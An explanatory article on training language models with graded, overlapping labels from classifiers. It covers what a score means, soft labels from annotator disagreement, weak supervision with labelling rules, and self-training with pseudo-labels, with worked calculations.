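# Training language models on graded labels produced by classifiers

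## What are graded, overlapping labels, and how can they train a language model?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often want a model to produce less of some kinds of text, such as insults or dangerous instructions, and more of others. They therefore need to know which texts in the training data, or which of the model's answers, belong to each kind. A graded label rates how far a text has a property on a scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 5, whereas an ordinary label gives only yes or no. Graded labels can also overlap, so the same article may be labeled both insulting and misleading. Most graded labels come from a classifier, or scorer, a model that takes a text and returns one or more numbers for how far a property applies.

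Training a language model usually runs in three stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so the model learns insults the same way it learns arithmetic. The second stage, fine-tuning, makes the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of examples chosen by developers, such as questions with good answers. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

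Developers can use graded labels at several stages of training. Before pretraining, they can remove texts based on their scores, or keep the texts and put a token for the label in front of each one (conditional training). In fine-tuning, they can use the scores to select examples or to give some more weight than others. In reinforcement learning, they can use the score as the reward.

Developers leave this labelling to classifiers because pretraining corpora, which run to trillions of words, are too large for people to read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 33,000 years to read one trillion words. Large language models can read faster, but they cost too much to use on everything. *LittleLearner* (2026), a paper on models trained only on text within primary-school knowledge, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational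 web pages, would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash model.

### From a seed set to a trained model

The cheaper route has five steps.

1. People, or a large model whose work people have checked, label a small seed set with care.
2. A developer trains a classifier on the seed set.
3. The classifier scores the whole corpus, or every answer that a language model gives.
4. The developer trains the language model with the help of the scores.
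5. A different judge, which had no part in the scoring, tests the result.

ELMOD, a German-first language model for mobile phones, shows how the first four fit together. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how ELMOD's developers had a 24-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral grade part of their corpus from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They then trained a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of scorer, on those grades. It takes an embedding of the text (a list of numbers that summarises the content) and returns a weighted sum. This scorer graded the entire corpus and put 53% of it in the lowest band, between 0 and 1. The developers trained models on differently graded data. The grade-1 version did about as well as the grade-0 version, and the grade-2 version did measurably better than both. These grades measured educational quality rather than harm, but the method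 is the same.

These grades are based on a written rubric. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes a version in which a page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising, and another if it touches on educational material in a superficial or disorganised way. It earns a third point if a teacher could use it, a fourth if it is also clear, consistent and suitable for grade school, and a fifth if it is outstanding. A 3 therefore has a stated meaning, unlike many scores between 0 and 1.

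The carefully checked set of labels can be very small. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 50 Romanian texts labelled by hand and 50 translated texts that kept their scores from an existing English classifier. The researchers used these 100 texts only to choose the best large model and prompt. That model then labelled a larger set, which they used to train the classifier.

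Harm is harder to label than educational value because it is rare. For *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded hundreds of thousands of random web pages from 0 to 5 on three properties (educational, scientific or technical, and toxic), and 94% of the pages got 0 for toxicity. A thousand random pages would thus include about sixty with any toxicity, which is very few for learning to tell the grades apart. Researchers therefore look for the examples they need. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) oversampled comments that a preliminary score marked as probably hateful or probably supportive. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a set of classifiers on existing labels and gave human annotators only the uncertain prompts, those with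 a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The annotators agreed with the original labels on only 72% of these prompts.

A large model's labels can also be consistently too high or too low, and a classifier that reproduces them perfectly will reproduce that error. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), people using the FineWeb-Edu rubric gave grades that averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had done the labelling. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier score changed most after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

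Precision and recall measure how well a classifier separates texts once a developer has set a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive texts that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The filter in *LittleLearner* strongly favors precision. On two test collections, it let through almost no documents beyond fifth-grade level but kept only 35–42% of the suitable ones. This is reasonable for a developer with text to spare, but one who wants to catch every set of instructions for a weapon needs high recall, even if precision is lower.

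The requirement to use a different judge for the final evaluation comes from experience with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used Perspective to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. It also supplied training labels for other classifiers. If Perspective wrongly marks a dialect as toxic, a developer who filters with it removes the dialect from the corpus, and the resulting model then scores better on a test that relies on Perspective because it avoids the dialect. Neither step can reveal the mistake. Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to rerun those measurements.

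### What a score of 0.6 can mean

Take the sentence "Someone should teach him a lesson", and suppose that its label for harm is 0.6.

A label of 0.6 may be a probability. There is a 60% chance that the sentence is a call to beat a man up and a 40% chance that it is a remark about a boy who cannot do fractions. The surrounding paragraph would settle which, and the right label would then be 1 or 0. But 0.6 may also be a severity. In that case the sentence is certainly a threat, worse than an insult and milder than a death threat, and more context would not change the label. Or 0.6 may be a vote share, if ten people read the sentence in context, all understood it the same way, and six of them called it harmful.

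Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences with this score, and the developer deletes everything above 0.5. If the score is a probability, the developer deletes about 600 harmful sentences and 400 harmless ones, and better labels would have saved the 400. If it is a severity, the developer deletes 1,000 moderate threats, and the only question is whether 0.5 is the right limit. If it is a vote share, the developer has sided with the majority in 1,000 disputes that more labelling would not resolve.

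Rewards raise the same difficulty. If 0.6 measures severity, a penalty of 0.6 suits a moderate threat when a death threat gets a penalty of 1. If 0.6 is a probability, that penalty makes sense only if all harms are equally bad. When harms differ in severity, the natural penalty is probability times severity, so a 5% chance of a harm with severity 1 gets a larger penalty (0.05) than a 60% chance of rudeness with severity 0.05 (0.03). If 0.6 is a vote share, choosing a single penalty means implicitly deciding whose judgement counts, and a developer might prefer to train the model to acknowledge that people differ.

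Some commercial filters distinguish the severity of content from the model's certainty about it. AWS's *Score definitions*, for the Bedrock service, defines severity as a property of the content, not the model's certainty, and allows scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For personal data in a text, the same service returns a confidence score instead. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives each category of harm both a probability and a severity; in its sample of a blocked answer, "dangerous content" has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. Google's older *Safety settings* page illustrates the difference with "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter might give the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe, though the second describes more severe violence.

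Civil Comments, a public dataset of about two million comments from news sites, uses vote shares as labels. According to TensorFlow's documentation, each value is the fraction of annotators who assigned the attribute to the comment. Such a fraction can serve as the probability that a reader will react a certain way, which is different from the probability that the comment will hurt anybody. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, if seven in ten raters call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic.

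Researchers have confused these readings even for a single tool. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains a Perspective score of 0.6 as six out of ten raters applying the label. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, defines the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score does not match prevalence, severity or annotator agreement, partly because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset with equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic text. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues found that 8% of 1.8 million comments were toxic. At that rate, a 60% probability of toxicity that was correct on the even mixture would fall to about 12%.

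A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the texts it scores at 0.6 should turn out to be harmful. It is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies warrant. For example, in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had people label tweets to British parliamentary candidates and found that a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of about 0.2. They also warn that a score twice as high does not mean that abuse is twice as likely or twice as strong.

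A usable severity scale takes deliberate construction. Kennedy and colleagues laid out eight levels of speech about groups of people, from supportive (−2) through neutral (0), hostile (2) and dehumanising (3) to genocidal (5). They asked 11,143 annotators ten separate questions about comments from a pool of 50,070, and combined the answers with a model from psychological testing:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

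The left side gives the odds that a rater picks answer k over the answer one step below. The term θ is the hatefulness of the comment, which is what the model is meant to measure. The other terms account for the other influences on the answer. They are δ, how hard it is for any comment to score on that question; τ_k, how hard that particular step is; and α, how much it takes for this rater to choose a higher answer. Because α is a separate term, a comment does not look milder just because its raters were tolerant. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls the underlying requirement invariance, which means that the scale must work the same way whoever does the rating. Jigsaw's toxicity score correlated at 0.66 with the finished scale, compared with 0.84 for the best models that the team trained to predict it. The comparison favours the models built for that purpose, but it suggests that a toxicity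 score is a poor substitute for a measure of severity.

### Several labels for one text

Before a classifier returns values between 0 and 1, it computes a raw number for each label, which can be positive or negative. Two functions can convert these raw numbers, and the choice decides whether labels may overlap. A sigmoid converts each one separately:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A softmax divides each label's share by the total over all labels, so that the results always add up to 1:

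softmax(z_i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Suppose that a text gets raw outputs of 2, 1 and −3 for three labels.

| Label | Raw output | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Misleading | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Threatening | −3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The sigmoid scores indicate that the text is probably insulting and probably also misleading. Under the softmax, "misleading" drops to 0.27, though the text is the same, because the scores must sum to 1 and the insult label takes up most of that total. A softmax is meant for picking the one label that fits best, so it is suitable only when exactly one label can be true.

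The softmax also fails on harmless text. If the raw outputs for a harmless text are each 5 lower, at −3, −4 and −8, the sigmoids fall to about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.0003, as they should. The softmax outputs stay the same, so the text still gets 0.73 for "insulting". Adding a "none of these" label would fix this, but not the problem with overlapping labels.

Real labels overlap, and often none applies. The four probabilities in Google Cloud's sample answer add up to about 1.40, whereas a softmax over those categories would make them add up to 1. Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* lists seven attributes for each comment, including insult, threat and identity attack, and has a separate column for severe toxicity. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, 59.62% of the posts carry at least one label for harmful content, so about 40% carry none.

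Separate scores let a developer filter text on several conditions at once, though combining conditions leaves less data. For *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a classifier gave several scores to each of 322 million rows of web text, and the researchers kept only rows above the median for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. Each condition alone would keep half the rows. Together they kept 16%, close to the 12.5% that three unrelated scores would keep, so the three labels evidently carried different information, which a single overall grade would have obscured.

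### Soft labels from disagreement

When several people label a text and disagree, the usual practice is to record the majority's choice as a hard label, which is a single class. A soft label keeps a probability for each class. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) illustrates this with HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers marked each post as hate speech, normal or offensive. If two choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the hard label is hate speech and the soft label is [0.67, 0, 0.33].

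The two kinds of label affect training differently because they produce different losses, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Suppose a classifier puts 98% on hate speech for this post and 1% on each of the other classes. Against the majority label, its loss is about 0.02, and training would push the 98% closer to 100%. Against the soft label, the loss (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the prediction equals the target) is about 0.91, and training lowers the 98% towards two thirds. Soft labels therefore train a classifier to be less confident where people are divided. Many projects discard this information. For example, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converted the vote shares in Civil Comments to majority labels, which are the same for a 51% share as for a 100% share.

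Three votes are a crude measurement, though. If 60% of all potential raters would call a post harmful, three random raters will still all give the same answer 28% of the time. The answer format can also create disagreement. A HateXplain rater who finds a post both hateful and offensive has to pick one label, which may account for some of the recorded disagreement between those two classes. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, the annotators' demographics affected the labels, and language models agreed with one another more than people did, so a panel of models would probably understate how much people disagree.

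Researchers differ on whether a text's label should reflect disagreement among raters. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to return a score that reflects how much people agree. Kennedy and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences between raters, some of whom are stricter than others, and would remove that effect from the text's score. The better approach depends on the use. A developer needs the raw division of opinion to predict how readers will react, but not to rank texts by severity.

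Some evidence suggests that soft labels make better classifiers. In *Don't waste a single annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from annotators' confidence and second choices as well as their disagreements. Classifiers trained on these labels performed better and were better calibrated, even when tested against hard labels. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave a premise unstated, a soft-label model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for its hard-label counterpart. The two models also had different training objectives, so the information about disagreement may not account for the whole improvement.

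A classifier trained on soft labels can seemingly learn to express uncertainty without learning very well when it is warranted. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which used Arabic comments that annotators had checked for sexism, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments where the annotators were split, but further from them where they were unanimous. The soft-label models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators had, and were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at identifying the comments that were contested.

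Soft labels can also change how a classifier is scored. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, estimates a probability for each of 1,200 items from the votes of three to six annotators, adjusting for each annotator's typical errors. If a classifier flags an item whose soft label is 0.6, the item counts as 0.6 of a correct flag and 0.4 of a false alarm. The paper computes precision and recall from these fractional counts, so a mistake on a disputed item lowers the scores less than a mistake on a clear one.

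## How can several unreliable labelling rules yield one probability?

A developer who cannot pay for many careful labels can often write some rough rules instead. For harmful text, one rule might flag slurs, another might flag instructions that mention explosives, and a third might use a language model to detect threats by the author. Each rule makes many mistakes. Weak supervision combines the rules' outputs into one probability for each text, then trains a classifier on those probabilities.

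The statistical method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to short programs instead of people, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a software system. The approach is still used, for example in *SALUS* (2026), which finds wrong reference answers in benchmarks for database queries.

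### Rules that vote or abstain

A labelling function takes a text and either votes for a label or abstains. *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (Gao and Goswami, 2021) used a rule for film reviews that votes "positive" if the review contains the word "masterpiece" and another that votes "negative" if it contains "horrible". Both abstain otherwise, since a review without the word "masterpiece" may still be positive.

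Rules of this kind are often accurate but have low coverage, meaning that they vote on a small share of texts. WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, includes a set of text messages with 73 hand-written rules for detecting spam. According to figures in *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the average rule votes on 0.7% of the messages and is right 97% of the time. Together, the rules cover 40.5% of the messages.

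### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Let Y be the unknown true label of a text, either harmful or harmless. Rule i votes with probability β_i, and when it votes, it is right with probability α_i. The label model, which is the part of the system that combines the votes, assigns a probability to every pattern of votes λ_1 to λ_m:

P(λ_1, …, λ_m, Y) = P(Y) × f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

The factor f_i is β_i α_i if the rule votes for the true label, β_i (1 − α_i) if it votes for the other one, and 1 − β_i if it abstains. Multiplying the factors assumes that the rules are independent given the true label, so among harmful texts, or among harmless ones, one rule's mistakes don't help predict another's. Since Y is unknown, the software adds up the probabilities for both values of Y. It then looks for the α and β that make the votes on the whole corpus most probable.

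It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal accuracy. But suppose that three rules vote on every text. Two independent rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = α_1 α_2 + (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)

which rearranges to

2 P(agree) − 1 = (2α_1 − 1)(2α_2 − 1).

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 62% of texts, rules 1 and 3 on 56%, and rules 2 and 3 on 54%, the left-hand sides are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2α_1 − 1)² = 0.36, so α_1 is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for α_2 and 0.6 for α_3.

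However, the square root has two solutions. Accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreements, so the method must assume the rules are mostly better than guessing.

Dawid and Skene's model is more general. It gives each labelling rule a table of error rates, with a separate entry for every combination of true and reported label, so a rule can be reliable on harmless texts and poor on harmful ones. The EM algorithm estimates these rates, starting from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It calculates each rule's error rates from the current labels, uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

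### From votes to a probability

Bayes' rule uses these accuracies to calculate the probability that a text is harmful. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The starting odds come from the prior, the share of harmful texts in the corpus. Each vote for "harmful" multiplies the odds by α / (1 − α), and each vote for "harmless" multiplies them by (1 − α) / α. An abstention leaves the odds unchanged because its probability, 1 − β, is the same for both labels.

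Suppose that 10% of texts are harmful and that rules with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 vote yes, yes and no. The prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111, and the posterior odds are

0.111 × 4 × 2.33 × 0.667 = 0.69

which is a probability of 0.69 / 1.69, or about 0.41. A majority vote would have labelled this text harmful, but it is more likely to be harmless. The result depends heavily on the prior. Gao and Goswami's version of the model assumes that both labels are equally common, and with that assumption the same three votes give 0.86.

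This number is a probability and not a severity, so a fourth vote for "harmful" would make harm more certain, but not worse.

The α in this formula is also easy to confuse with precision. Suppose a keyword appears in 20% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are harmful, 69% of the texts with the keyword are harmful, so the rule's precision is 0.69. A developer who enters 0.69 as the accuracy gets a probability of 0.20 for these texts. This is too low because precision already includes the prior, and the formula applies it again. The correct factor for this rule is 20% divided by 1%, or 20, which gives 0.69.

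Some published formulas don't use Bayes' rule. Gao and Goswami weight each labelling rule's vote by its share of the rules' total accuracy, add up the weights for each label, and apply a softmax to the sums. In the example this gives 0.61, and it can never give more than 0.73, however many rules agree. But they trained their classifier only on texts with a probability above 0.8, so their software presumably calculated the probability differently.

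### Training a classifier on the probabilities

The developer could use these probabilities as the final labels, but many texts get no votes from the rules. In WRENCH's Spouse dataset, where the task is to find mentions of married couples in news articles, only 25.8% of the training examples get at least one vote. A classifier trained on those examples can learn other signs of the same label and use them to label the rest.

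The classifier learns with a noise-aware loss, which is the loss it should expect if the label really is harmful with probability p:

loss = p × loss if harmful + (1 − p) × loss if harmless

Training on the text with p = 0.41 moves the classifier's prediction for that text towards 0.41, as a soft label from human raters would. The uncertainty here comes from the rules' errors rather than from disagreement among raters.

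The trained classifier can be better than the labels it learned from. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) used vision-language models to vote on whether aerial images showed ephemeral gullies, a kind of soil erosion. The label model did slightly worse than the best voter, but the classifier trained on its output was over 5% more accurate than any voter.

### How well it works

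Gao and Goswami tested the whole procedure on 25,000 film reviews, using keyword rules and no hand-labelled reviews. Their classifier was 76.8% accurate, compared with 77.2% for the same kind of classifier trained on all the true labels. Self-training from 1,000 labelled reviews reached 72.4%. With a different text representation, their classifier fell further behind the one trained on true labels, at 74.9% against 78.2%. They also report that weak supervision greatly outperformed majority voting, but their majority-vote classifier ranked reviews far worse than random guessing would, which looks more like an error in the set-up than a weakness of voting.

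Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) provide a better comparison in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*. They trained the same classifier on labels from several sources and measured F1, a single number that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Their own method, WeaSEL, trains the classifier together with a neural network that sets the weight of each rule separately for every text.

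| Source of training labels | Spouse (9 rules) | Professor or teacher (99 rules) | IMDb reviews (136 rules) | IMDb reviews (12 rules) | Amazon reviews (175 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | not available | 90.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Small validation set only | 20.4 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 84.2 |
| Majority vote | 40.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 84.2 |
| Snorkel | 48.8 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 80.5 |
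| WeaSEL | 52.0 | 87.0 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 86.6 |

Snorkel's estimated accuracies helped a great deal on Spouse, where positive examples are rare. They made results worse on the Amazon reviews and made little difference elsewhere. On the IMDb reviews, the choice of rules mattered more than the choice of label model, and going from 12 rules to 136 raised Snorkel's F1 by almost 8 points. Snorkel still scored 4.5 to 12.4 points below training on true labels. The researchers also tuned all of these methods on a hand-labelled validation set. On the Amazon reviews, a classifier trained only on that validation set did as well as one trained on the majority vote of 175 rules.

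### When rules share their mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a rule with an accuracy of 0.8 votes yes on a text with a prior of 0.1. The odds become 0.111 × 4 = 0.44, a probability of 0.31. A developer then adds a copy of the rule, perhaps without noticing that two keyword lists have the same origin. The copy also votes yes, so the label model multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds rise to 1.78 and the probability to 0.64, although there is no new evidence.

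That calculation assumes that the developer knows the accuracies. The result is worse if the label model has to estimate them from how often the rules agree. Suppose it has the rule, its copy, and an independent rule with an accuracy of 0.7. The copies agree on every text, and each agrees with the third rule 62% of the time. The formula for three rules then gives (2α − 1)² = 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1, so both copies appear perfect. The estimated accuracy of the independent rule falls to 0.62, and the text that should have got a probability of 0.31 gets 1. A classifier trained on such labels can learn the same overconfidence.

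Real rules are seldom exact copies of each other, but many overlap. Developers can specify particular dependencies in some label models, or use methods that try to detect them from the votes. According to Rühling Cachay and colleagues, most libraries and research papers still assume that the rules are independent, and specifying the dependencies wrongly can also substantially reduce performance.

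Another precaution is to draw the rules from different kinds of evidence. In *SALUS*, the outputs of rules from different categories had an average correlation of only 0.081, and removing a single category lowered F1 by up to 0.044. However, a low correlation between outputs does not prove that the rules' errors are independent, because the outputs of rules that are barely better than guessing also hardly correlate.

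### What a small labelled set adds

A hundred or so hand-labelled texts can repair several of these weaknesses. They let us measure each rule's accuracy directly, so the estimates no longer depend on agreement between rules. If a rule is right on 80 of 100 texts, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so accuracies of 0.72 and 0.88 are both within two standard errors. An accuracy of 0.72 multiplies the odds by 2.6, while 0.88 multiplies them by 7.3. When harm is rare, the estimate for harmful texts alone is even less precise. At a prior of 0.1, a random hundred would include about ten harmful texts, and a rule that catches eight of the ten has a standard error of 13 points.

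Developers can also use the labelled texts to estimate the prior, which many label models take as given, but only if the texts are a random sample. If a developer had filled the seed set with likely positives, the estimate would be far too high.

A third use is creating the rules. The system in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates candidate rules automatically, some based on surface features of the text and others on its structure or meaning. It estimates the precision of the structural and semantic candidates on labelled examples and uses Snorkel to combine the rules' votes.

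### Language models as labelling functions

Keyword rules miss paraphrases, which a language model can recognise. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) turned questions to a model into labelling functions. To detect spam among YouTube comments, they asked the model whether each comment asks the reader to do something. "Yes" counts as a vote for spam and any other answer as an abstention, since plenty of spam makes no such request. Another prompt replaced a rule that searched for the phrase "check out". The rule had 100% precision and 45% recall. With the prompt, recall rose to 58% because the model also accepted phrases with a similar meaning, but precision fell to 76% because it sometimes accepted wrong ones.

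With T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, combining such narrow questions gave a final classifier that was 92.0% accurate on the YouTube comments, compared with 58.7% when the model was asked directly whether a comment was spam. On Spouse, combining questions raised F1 from 41.5 to 62.9, while the hand-written rules scored 37.9. With three GPT-3 models, the direct question did better in four of nine comparisons. All of these models are from 2022 or earlier. Current models answer direct questions far more reliably, so splitting up a question probably helps less now.

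A language model can also write the rules, which then take almost no compute to run on a large corpus. Huang and colleagues had Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, write labelling functions. Coverage rose from 40.5% to 100% on the text messages and from 25.8% to 100% on Spouse, and the final F1 scores rose by 4 and 5 points. Full coverage is not clearly an advantage, though. One of the functions that Codex wrote for the YouTube comments votes "spam" if it finds a word like "subscribe" or "watch" and "not spam" otherwise, although the instructions allowed it to abstain. On Spouse, the functions from the simplest prompt voted on every example and were right 81% of the time on average, while always voting "not married" would have been right about 93% of the time.

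Language models used as voters can repeat one another's errors, much like copied rules. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Choosing models from different companies would not have solved this, since the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different model families. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates accuracies from agreement, did not help much either, ranging from 1.3 percentage points below a majority vote to 0.8 above it across four test collections. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes such dependence to shared pretraining data, model families and later training.

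Some newer label models are designed to represent the dependence between judges. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors that can affect all the judges at once, such as a text's length or formality, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges directly. Such a correction can bring the 0.64 in the earlier example back towards 0.31, but it cannot supply the missing independent evidence. Smith and colleagues asked a single model different questions and found that its mistakes were only weakly correlated, which suggests that varying the question may make mistakes more independent than varying the model does.

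### Several labels for one text

The label models described so far choose one label per text. For labels that can overlap, such as "insulting" and "misleading", Rubrix's *Weak supervision in multi-label text classification tasks* stores the votes in a three-dimensional table of texts, rules and labels. According to the tutorial, Snorkel and FlyingSquid, another label model, do not support such tasks. The tutorial instead assigns a label whenever at least one rule votes for it, so every probability is either 0 or 1.

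The tutorial's 22 rules for comments with six overlapping emotions covered about a third of the comments with 94% precision, and the resulting classifier had an F1 of 0.54. F1 was 0.59 on research papers with six overlapping subjects. The only rule for quantitative biology was the word "gene", and the classifier found 1% of the papers on that subject.

A developer who wants graded values can run a separate yes-or-no label model for each label, each with its own prior, and then train a classifier with one sigmoid per label. A rule that detects insults should abstain on whether the text is misleading, because a "no" would lower the probability of "misleading" without any evidence. Each label also needs some rules that can vote "no". If every rule votes "yes" or abstains, there are no disagreements from which to estimate accuracy. Separate models also ignore relations between labels, such as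 the overlap between threats and insults.

### Confidence intervals for the probabilities

The developer still doesn't know how far to trust a figure such as 0.41. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute an interval without assuming that the rules are independent. The developer measures exactly how often each rule abstains and how often two rules disagree on the unlabelled corpus, then estimates each rule's error rate from 100 labelled examples, with a margin for sampling error. Many assignments of probabilities to the texts would fit these measurements. For any group of texts, the method finds the highest and lowest average probability of harm among those assignments, and these two averages are the ends of the interval.

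Disagreements narrow the range because two rules' error rates cannot differ by more than the share of texts on which they disagree. If one rule is wrong on 15–25% of texts and another disagrees with it on 10%, the second must be wrong on 5–35%. A copied rule makes the same errors as the original, so it excludes no further assignments and is not counted twice.

Developers can use the intervals to find overconfident labels before training. If a developer plans to accept every label with a probability above 0.9, but the interval for those texts is 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold is far too lenient. In tests on animal images with 36 rules, the intervals based on standard errors always contained the true share.

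The method also produces probabilities of its own, by minimising the loss under the worst assignment that fits the measurements. Álvarez and colleagues compared its calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual shares, with that of other label models on eight datasets. Its error was lower than Snorkel's on six of them, including a set of foetal heart recordings, where it was 0.08 compared with Snorkel's 0.39. That comparison is uneven because Snorkel did not have the 100 labelled examples, but a rival method that did have them was worse on five datasets and equal on three. The method was still poorly calibrated on some datasets, with an error of 0.30 on the text messages.

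Such an interval applies to the share of harmful texts in a group, not to a single text. It is wide when the group is small or there are few rules. Its guarantee also depends on the margins for the error rates, so if the 100 labelled examples differ from the rest of the corpus, the true share can lie outside the interval.

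## How can a few thousand labels be extended to billions of documents?

A developer can train a classifier on a small seed set and then use the classifier to label everything else. If the seed set is too small to train a good classifier, one remedy is self-training, in which the classifier also learns from its own labels for new text. Developers of large corpora now mostly have a large model label a sample instead, then train a small classifier to reproduce those labels.

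### The self-training loop

Self-training repeats a few steps.

1. Train a classifier on the seed set.
2. Use it to label a large amount of unlabelled text.
3. Drop the labels with low confidence, or give them less weight.
4. Train the classifier again on the remaining labels, usually together with the seed set.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the labels hardly change.

Researchers call the labels from step 2 pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels can teach the classifier something because unlabelled text shows which expressions occur together. Suppose every threat in the seed set contains the word "kill". The classifier confidently labels new messages that contain "kill" as threats, and some of these also contain "watch your back". After retraining, it can recognise a threat that contains "watch your back" but not "kill".

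The simplest version, hard pseudo-labeling, keeps only texts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.95, and treats their labels as certain. A text at 0.96 gets a target of 1 in the next round, while a text at 0.90 is dropped. The threshold is difficult to choose because a high one keeps mostly texts that resemble the seed set, from which the classifier learns little, while a lower one admits more wrong labels. If a classifier trained on 2,000 texts labels 100,000 more with confidence above 0.95 but is right on only 90% of them, the next round contains 10,000 wrong labels, five times the number of labels in the seed set.

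### Sharpened soft targets

The alternative is to keep every text and use probabilities as targets. These targets have to be more confident than the classifier's own predictions, because training it to predict 0.70 where it already predicts 0.70 changes nothing.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Text Classification Using Label Names Only*, used a formula from earlier work on clustering. It squares each probability, divides by the class's total, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

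q_ij = (p_ij² / f_j) / (p_i1² / f_1 + … + p_iK² / f_K)

Here p_ij is the predicted probability that text i belongs to class j, f_j is the sum of these probabilities over all texts, and K is the number of classes.

If a text has a 0.70 probability of being harmful, and the harmful and harmless classes have equal totals in the corpus, the totals cancel and the target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. If the classifier fully adopts each target, the next two are 0.97 and 0.999. Each round squares the odds, from 2.3 to 5.4 to 30 and so on, so even a prediction of 0.55 reaches 0.96 after four rounds.

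Sharpening adds no new evidence. If 70% of the texts that started at 0.70 are harmful, 70% of them are still harmful two rounds later, when the classifier gives them 0.97. Sharpening can therefore make the classifier badly overconfident.

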